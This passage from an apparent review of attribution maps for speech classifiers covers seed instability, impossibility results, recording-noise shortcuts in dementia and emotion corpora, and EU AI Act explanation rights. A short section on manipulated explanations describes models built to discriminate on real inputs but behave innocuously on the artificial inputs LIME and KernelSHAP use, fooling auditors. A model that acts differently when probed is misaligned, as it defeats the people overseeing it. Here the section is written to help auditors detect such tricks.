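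Collinearity, meaning strong correlation between features, is a reason to expect two such models to exist, but it isn't part of this argument. Caraker and colleagues show that they exist if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and random training treats both features alike. Each order of the two features then has a probability of one half. Speech frames meet these conditions only approximately, since the first frame of a vowel still carries traces of the consonant before it.

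Two correlated measurements can still be ranked consistently if their importance clearly differs. In the tumour data, one such pair, with a correlation of 0.82, changed places in only 2% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, changed places in 48%.

The theorem concerns importance averaged over many inputs, but the proof also works for scores on a single recording. A map of one deployed model can still be correct. Someone who needs to explain only copy A can give up stability and report that frame 21 mattered more to it, but they can't present that order as a property of every model trained the same way.

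### Identical scores for different behaviour

Even perfect agreement between maps would not show that they answer the analyst's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Completeness is the same condition on the sum of the scores as for integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

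Suppose an analyst asks whether making one word slightly louder would raise the probability of "angry". The volume is the only feature, 1 is the actual volume, and the probabilities are invented:

| Volume | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 (actual) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Any complete method gives the volume a score of 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 for both classifiers. This score correctly measures the effect of silencing the word, but not the effect of turning it up, which raises the probability for A and lowers it for B.

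The theorem covers any rule that uses only these scores to decide between two descriptions of how the output changes near the actual input. Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's chances of being right when the first or the second description is true, each taken for the worst-case model. The result is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 and 0.5, and always giving the same answer scores 1 and 0, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and a reference input outside the range of changes in question.

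A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on five tables of data and three image collections. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better on the images. The image experiments used single pixels as features, which are more like waveform samples than words, so the results may not apply to longer segments of speech.

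Their advice is to define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To detect whether an output is sensitive to a feature, they test random values of the feature, and the chance of detection after n queries is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range of feature values tested, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%. Varying ten features together requires about 20,000 queries for more than 90%. It is therefore much cheaper to ask about the volume of one word than about every frame inside it. The value of L for a speech model is usually unknown, however, and a model that reacts sharply to small edits needs more queries.

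### Emotion recognition

No published study appears to have repeated the nine-seed experiment for emotion classifiers. The closest evidence is from Hjuler and colleagues, who compared two classifiers, but they scored frequency bands rather than frames and didn't compare retrained copies of one model. They also used the same random masks for both classifiers, so their results don't include LIME's sampling error.

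Emotion will probably resemble gender more than commands, because its cues are often spread over the whole utterance. "Neutral" may be especially unstable if classifiers recognise it by the absence of emotional cues, as in the class without "John". Emotion classifiers also make many more errors than the copies in the nine-seed experiment, so it is harder to assume they use the same evidence. A repeat of the experiment should compare maps only on recordings that all copies label the same, and report agreement separately for each emotion.

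Grouping scores into windows after computing them does not test whether the scores are reliable, and no one has yet run that test. One way would be to retrain the classifiers of Nasr and colleagues and check whether the same windows rank highest again.

### Wider segments, ties and intervals

For a task that depends on specific words, the analyst should mask whole words rather than average frame scores. Wider units don't guarantee agreement, however. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of models that plan delivery routes, the top-ranked stop was the same in about half of the comparisons between seeds. The top-ranked group of features matched in 95% to 99% of comparisons for one design but about 63% for others. Agreement is also likely to increase somewhat by chance when there are fewer units to choose from.

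Training several copies lets the analyst check whether a difference in relevance is larger than its variation between seeds. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error:

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation / √M)

where M is the number of copies. These are invented differences for five copies:

| Comparison | Differences in relevance | Average | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
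| "fine" minus "I'm" | 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.30 | 17.6 |
| Frame 21 minus frame 22 | 0.04, −0.02, 0.05, −0.03, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The analyst can rank "fine" above "I'm" but should report the two frames as tied. Caraker and colleagues use a threshold of 1.96, but with only five copies, the usual t-test threshold of 2.78 is safer. A recording with 49 frames has 1,176 pairs of frames, so even if all frames were equally relevant, about 59 pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance.

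More copies can sometimes settle the order of a tied pair. Caraker and colleagues estimate that to keep the chance of reversing a pair's order at 5%, the number of copies, M, must be at least 2.71 times the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the average difference. The two frames would need about 34 copies, which is rarely worthwhile for sounds 20 milliseconds apart.

In their comparison on synthetic data, rankings of correlated features from single models reversed in 16% to 19% of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models reduced the reversal rate to 3% to 4%. Ranking features only when their confidence intervals didn't overlap reduced it to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but left almost half of the pairs unranked.

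Attributions averaged over training seeds describe what the training procedure tends to produce, and the deployed model may differ from that average. For a single deployed model, the analyst can instead calculate intervals by repeating the attribution with new masks, small shifts of the recording and a second way of filling the masked frames. It helps to state whether a map's intervals come from several seeds or from one model, because a narrow interval for one model doesn't imply that a retrained copy would give similar attributions.

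Reliability also varies between inputs, so one average for a whole test set isn't enough. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measured how well four models' explanations agreed on each input, then checked whether a fifth model's explanation agreed too. The fifth agreed 89% of the time when the agreement score was above 0.7, and 34% of the time, barely above chance, when it was below 0.5. An analyst could use a similar score to decide which recordings get a ranked map and which get only a list of tied segments.

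## What goes wrong when attributions are relied on

A relevance map can be faithful and repeatable and still mislead its reader. It explains one output for one recording, but people usually want to know something broader, such as whether a classifier really recognises anger.

### From where to what

When Bolaños and colleagues explained a classifier's output for a recording of happy speech, one map peaked at the word "great". As with "fine" in the angry "I'm fine", the score alone can't show whether the word or the voice mattered, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to positive words.

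Some listeners also assume that highlighted moments show which vocal feature mattered. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021), people judged emotions in recorded voices with the help of a colour bar that marked relevant moments. One participant thought the bar showed changes in the speaker's tone. Another used the intonation of the highlighted words to work out the emotion, although the bar did not show that intonation was what made them relevant.

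Sarpong and Commey list further misreadings found in published papers, including the claim that a feature with a high attribution score matters for the underlying phenomenon. This mistake is especially easy to make in medicine. If a dementia classifier gives high relevance to pauses, a doctor may take that as evidence that pauses are a symptom. Pauses may well be a symptom, but the classifier could also be responding to sound the microphone picked up while nobody was speaking.

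### Diagnoses from silence

Something like this happened with the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which older people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained wav2vec 2.0 classifiers on different parts of these recordings and of a similar Mandarin collection. For the silence-only version, they joined all the silent stretches of a recording together, which removed the lengths of the individual pauses. These are the accuracies:

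| Audio | Pitt, original | Pitt, after noise reduction and volume normalisation | Mandarin, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

Even a simple classifier that used only low-level acoustic features of the silence reached 87.6% accuracy. Noise reduction and normalisation removed most of the effect. The same processing barely changed the accuracy on whole Mandarin recordings (80.7%), so it probably didn't destroy much useful speech.

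A model trained only on the participants' speech could also diagnose dementia from the interviewer's speech, with 83.1% accuracy. Background noise shared by both voices is a more likely explanation than interviewers talking differently to people with dementia, because the same test on the Mandarin recordings reached only 64.1%.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for the same problem in five other clinical corpora. The table gives weighted F1 scores (1 is perfect) for classifiers that used wav2vec 2.0 features:

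| Corpus | Task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

In 8 of 15 comparisons, including those with two sets of hand-designed features, classifiers did at least as well on silence as on the full recording. Three of the eight come from UCLASS, which contains only people who stutter. The task there was to identify where the recording was made, which silence would be expected to reveal. Two come from DAIC-WOZ, where about three-quarters of the participants are not depressed. Always answering "not depressed" would give a weighted F1 of about 0.66, so the classifiers learned little from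 the full recordings either.

The other three come from TORGO, where the test set contains about 20% of the speakers, or three people. In the two Parkinson's corpora, silence did worse in all six comparisons, though twice by only 0.01. The Pitt result is therefore much stronger evidence of a recording shortcut than any of these.

Most of these experiments trained new classifiers on silence. They show that the recordings contain a cue, but not that a classifier trained on full recordings depends on it. To test an existing classifier, an analyst could mix background noise from patients' recordings into those of healthy people, and vice versa, and check whether the diagnoses change.

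### From low relevance to no influence

Jouaiti and Ma also trained classifiers on only the first second of each recording and tested them on full recordings. The weighted F1 was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.68 to 0.82 for training on full recordings. Removing the first second did not affect performance, so by that test it looks irrelevant, even though it contains enough information for the task. In TORGO, 85% of these first seconds contained no speech, so the information probably came from the recording conditions.

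The same thing can happen inside a single model whenever several frames carry the same evidence. A low leave-one-out score for one pause therefore does not prove that the model ignores pauses. Showing that requires masking all the pauses at once.

### When a frame map exposes a shortcut

A frame map works best for a shortcut confined to a few frames, such as the coughs that Bolaños and colleagues planted in happy speech. If every recording from a memory clinic began with the sound of a closing door, masking that sound would probably change the diagnosis, and the first few frames would stand out on the map.

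Room noise is much harder to detect because it is present in every frame. Suppose a recording has 50 frames, all with the same hum, and any one of them is enough for the model to predict the label. Leave-one-out then gives every frame a score of 0 and Shapley values give every frame 0.02, so neither map has a peak to investigate.

A method that multiplies by the input can be even more misleading. The hum continues underneath the speech, and the speech frames are louder, so most of the relevance may fall on the patient's words. A doctor would then see the map they hoped for, even though the model relies on the hum.

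Scoring frequencies as well as times can help if the noise is confined to a narrow band, because the noise may appear as a horizontal stripe across the spectrogram. If the noise covers all frequencies, running the classifier on silence or swapping backgrounds between recordings is a better test than any attribution map.

### From a sensible-looking map to a sound model

*Explainable Lightweight Compact Deep Models for Speech Emotion Recognition*, from July 2026, shows how easily a plausible picture can be mistaken for proof. It describes a network with only 33,208 parameters, trained on SAVEE, a set of 480 recordings in which four men act seven emotions. The paper reports 96.875% accuracy on a speaker left out of training.

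The paper concludes that the model focuses on "meaningful emotional cues rather than spurious patterns". Its only evidence for this is a set of pictures of one utterance labelled "surprise", in which attention weights peak at certain moments and Grad-CAM highlights low-to-middle frequencies while the man is speaking.

The pictures show only that, for this utterance, the pooling gave some frames more weight and activity in some regions of the convolutional layer raised the score for "surprise". Most of the energy of speech lies at low-to-middle frequencies anyway, so a network that recognised the speaker or the sentence could produce a similar picture.

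The paper also states that the model ignores the silent padding at the end of the recording, citing a spectrogram in which the padding is dark. But the spectrogram is the model's input, so it would look the same whether or not the model used the padding. The model could use it, because the amount of padding reveals how long the utterance was, and that could be a cue to the emotion.

The sentences in SAVEE are a more serious concern. Ten of the fifteen sentences for each emotion are specific to that emotion, according to *Affective social anthropomorphic intelligent system* (2023), and all four men read the same 120 sentences (*Exploring Wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuning for improved speech emotion recognition*, 2021). A network trained on three of the speakers could therefore learn which sentences go with which emotion and apply this to the fourth.

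The accuracy is also surprisingly high. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven published emotion models, once with the same speakers in the training and test sets and once with separate speakers. On SAVEE, these were the accuracies:

| Models | Same speakers | New speaker | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models trained with altered copies of the recordings | 83–89% | 25–30% | 55–63 |
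| Three models trained without such copies | 55–84% | 33–59% | 22–31 |

A quarter of SAVEE is neutral, so always answering "neutral" would be right 25% of the time. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the drops to models recognising the speaker instead of the emotion. All four speakers recorded the same mix of emotions, so identity alone doesn't predict the label and can't fully explain the drops. The models may have learned how each man sounds when he is angry. For the first group, the same-speaker test also seems to have included altered copies of training recordings, which would explain why that group's drops are about twice as large.

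None of the seven models came close to 96.875% on a new speaker. The figure also doesn't fit the described test set of one speaker's 120 recordings, because 96.875% of 120 is 116.25, which isn't a whole number. It fits 93 correct answers out of 96. Those 96 recordings could be a random fifth of the 480, which would mix speakers, or three full batches of 32 from one speaker, if the software dropped the incomplete last batch. The paper doesn't explain the number, so readers can't tell whether the test kept the speakers apart.

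The maps still need a deletion test across the whole test set, with random frames as a control. To rule out the sentences as a shortcut, the test could use only the three sentences that every speaker recorded in all the emotions. Holding out each man in turn would then give at least 84 recordings in which the words can't reveal the label.

### From one utterance to the model in general

Even a correct explanation of one utterance may describe an exception. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, combined the explanations of many recordings. They worked with everyday sounds and trained classifiers on data in which one sound usually accompanied another, such as laughter with applause. Their procedure had four steps:

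1. Find the most relevant 10% of each clip by masking, and silence the rest.
2. Have six language models that take audio as input describe what remains.
3. Have a text model find descriptions that recur across 30 clips of a class and are specific to that class.
4. Keep a description if at least three of the six audio models led to it.

They then tested each classifier on clips with and without the accompanying sound. Recall is the share of clips the classifier got right, averaged over the target class and all other classes:

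| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Descriptions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

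The classifiers had learned the first four shortcuts but not the clock. The descriptions clearly identified three of those four, but described wind only as "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the clips to recognise it. This is consistent with the difficulty of finding noise that fills the whole recording.

The two test sets contained different clips of the target sound, so the drop in recall isn't entirely due to the missing sound. A classifier trained without wind also did better on the bird clips with wind than on those without it (0.85 compared with 0.76). The clips with wind may have been easier, which could account for nearly half of the drop for birds.

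The descriptions also included false leads, such as "explosion" and "beep" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. The researchers think the audio models mistook dense applause for an explosion and abruptly cut music for a beep. Comparing the list with one for a classifier trained on other data helps filter out such errors.

### Manipulated explanations

The errors described so far were unintentional, but a developer may also want to hide what a model uses. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) changed the Grad-CAM and relevance propagation maps of synthetic-music detectors without changing the detectors' predictions. Sarpong and Commey describe similar results for images.

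Researchers have also shown, on tables of data, that a developer can build deception into the model itself. The model discriminates on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and KernelSHAP create, so the explanations look harmless. There appears to be no published example for speech, but long runs of exact zeros are rare in natural recordings, and a model could easily learn to detect them. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer should therefore rely mainly on complete, natural recordings that differ in one respect, such as the same sentence in two tones of voice.

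### Trust in a model that displays explanations

*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* is one of the few studies of how relevance maps affect people who judge speech. The researchers recruited 175 participants, excluded 14 who never played a clip, and compared five groups. Relevance bars did not help participants name the emotion. Participants did better when they could hear clips of other emotions for comparison and read how the voices differed, for instance in shrillness. Adding relevance bars to these clips and descriptions removed the benefit.

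One participant called the bar helpful for finding the most important part, then chose the wrong emotion. But the main study can't show whether maps make people accept a model's mistakes, because participants didn't see the model's predictions. The researchers hid them after people in a pilot study tended to copy the prediction instead of studying the explanation.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), people who saw explanations were more confident than those who didn't. That comparison covered only cases where participants had correctly predicted how the system would perform, so the extra confidence may have been justified. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations of an AI system's answer without checking them.

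However, an exploratory experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), also not on audio, found that people over-relied on the AI less when its explanation was more salient, and that they did not follow the AI when they knew it was wrong. Explanations may therefore help when they make errors easy to spot. Relevance maps of speech seldom do this, because a highlighted word looks much the same whether the label "angry" is right or wrong.

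### Explanations under the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organisation must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium, points out that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

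The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026, amends the Act. It postpones the main duties for listed systems until 2 December 2027, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX and had a starting date of 2 August 2026, so it seems to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

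The EU AI Act's transparency rules for emotion recognition have applied since 2 August 2026, as Reed Smith notes in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment leaves existing bans in place. An employer who scores call-centre staff on the emotions in their voices may therefore be breaking the law, even if the employer can explain the scores well.

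A relevance map alone would probably not satisfy Article 86. Suppose a company rejects a complaint partly because its software labelled the caller "aggressive". The caller needs to know how much the label counted, what else the company considered and whether an employee reviewed the decision. A map of the call contains none of this. The company could use the map to tell the caller that the software reacted mainly to their raised voice in the last ten seconds, but only after a test has shown that the raised voice caused the label.

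### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Used carefully, an attribution can help researchers choose their next experiment. Jouaiti and Ma calculated Shapley values for the acoustic features of their TORGO classifiers, and the highest values were for loudness features. Loudness depends on the microphone's position and settings, so the classifiers could plausibly have used it as a shortcut. Jouaiti and Ma then gave all recordings the same average volume and retrained the classifiers. The F1 score for silence rose from 0.90 to 0.92, so the classifiers didn't need differences in overall volume. From the Shapley values alone, the researchers might have wrongly attributed the classifiers' performance to those differences.

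Tests have supported other hypotheses based on attribution maps. In the AudioMNIST study, the maps suggested that the network used low frequencies to identify the speaker's gender, and rescaling the frequencies made it choose the opposite gender most of the time.

Analysts may be able to find the important shortcuts without maps, especially when the shortcut is noise that runs through the whole recording. Liu and colleagues found one in the Pitt corpus by testing the silence, after noticing that accuracy was far higher than on cleaned versions of similar recordings. It makes sense to test every classifier on silence, new speakers and new recording sites whatever the maps look like, and to use maps to find cues that nobody thought of. The analyst should then test each idea on recordings other than the ones that suggested it.

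### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the output, the unit, the reference input, the settings and the tests of faithfulness, as well as display choices such as clipping or smoothing the scores. It doesn't require an experiment on the suspected cue itself, which is what separates a hypothesis from a finding. The following report on a classifier that labelled "I've had enough of you" as angry includes one (all results are invented):

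| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output explained | The logit of "angry" for one recording, from the deployed model |
| Unit | Whole words, located by forced alignment, with signed scores |
| Reference input | Background noise from the same recording, then average energy as a second filling |
| Method settings | Exact Shapley values from all 32 combinations of the five words |
| Random baseline | Masking "enough" lowered the logit by 2.1; masking random stretches of the same length lowered it by 0.4 on average |
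| Repeats | "Enough" ranked first in all 10 repeats with slightly shifted audio and under both fillings; no retrained copies tested |
| Confirming intervention | Splicing in a calm "enough" lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.45; splicing in another angry "enough" lowered it only to 0.88 |

The intervention supports the claim that the tone of "enough" raised the probability of "angry" in this recording. Without it, the analyst could report only that "enough" mattered.
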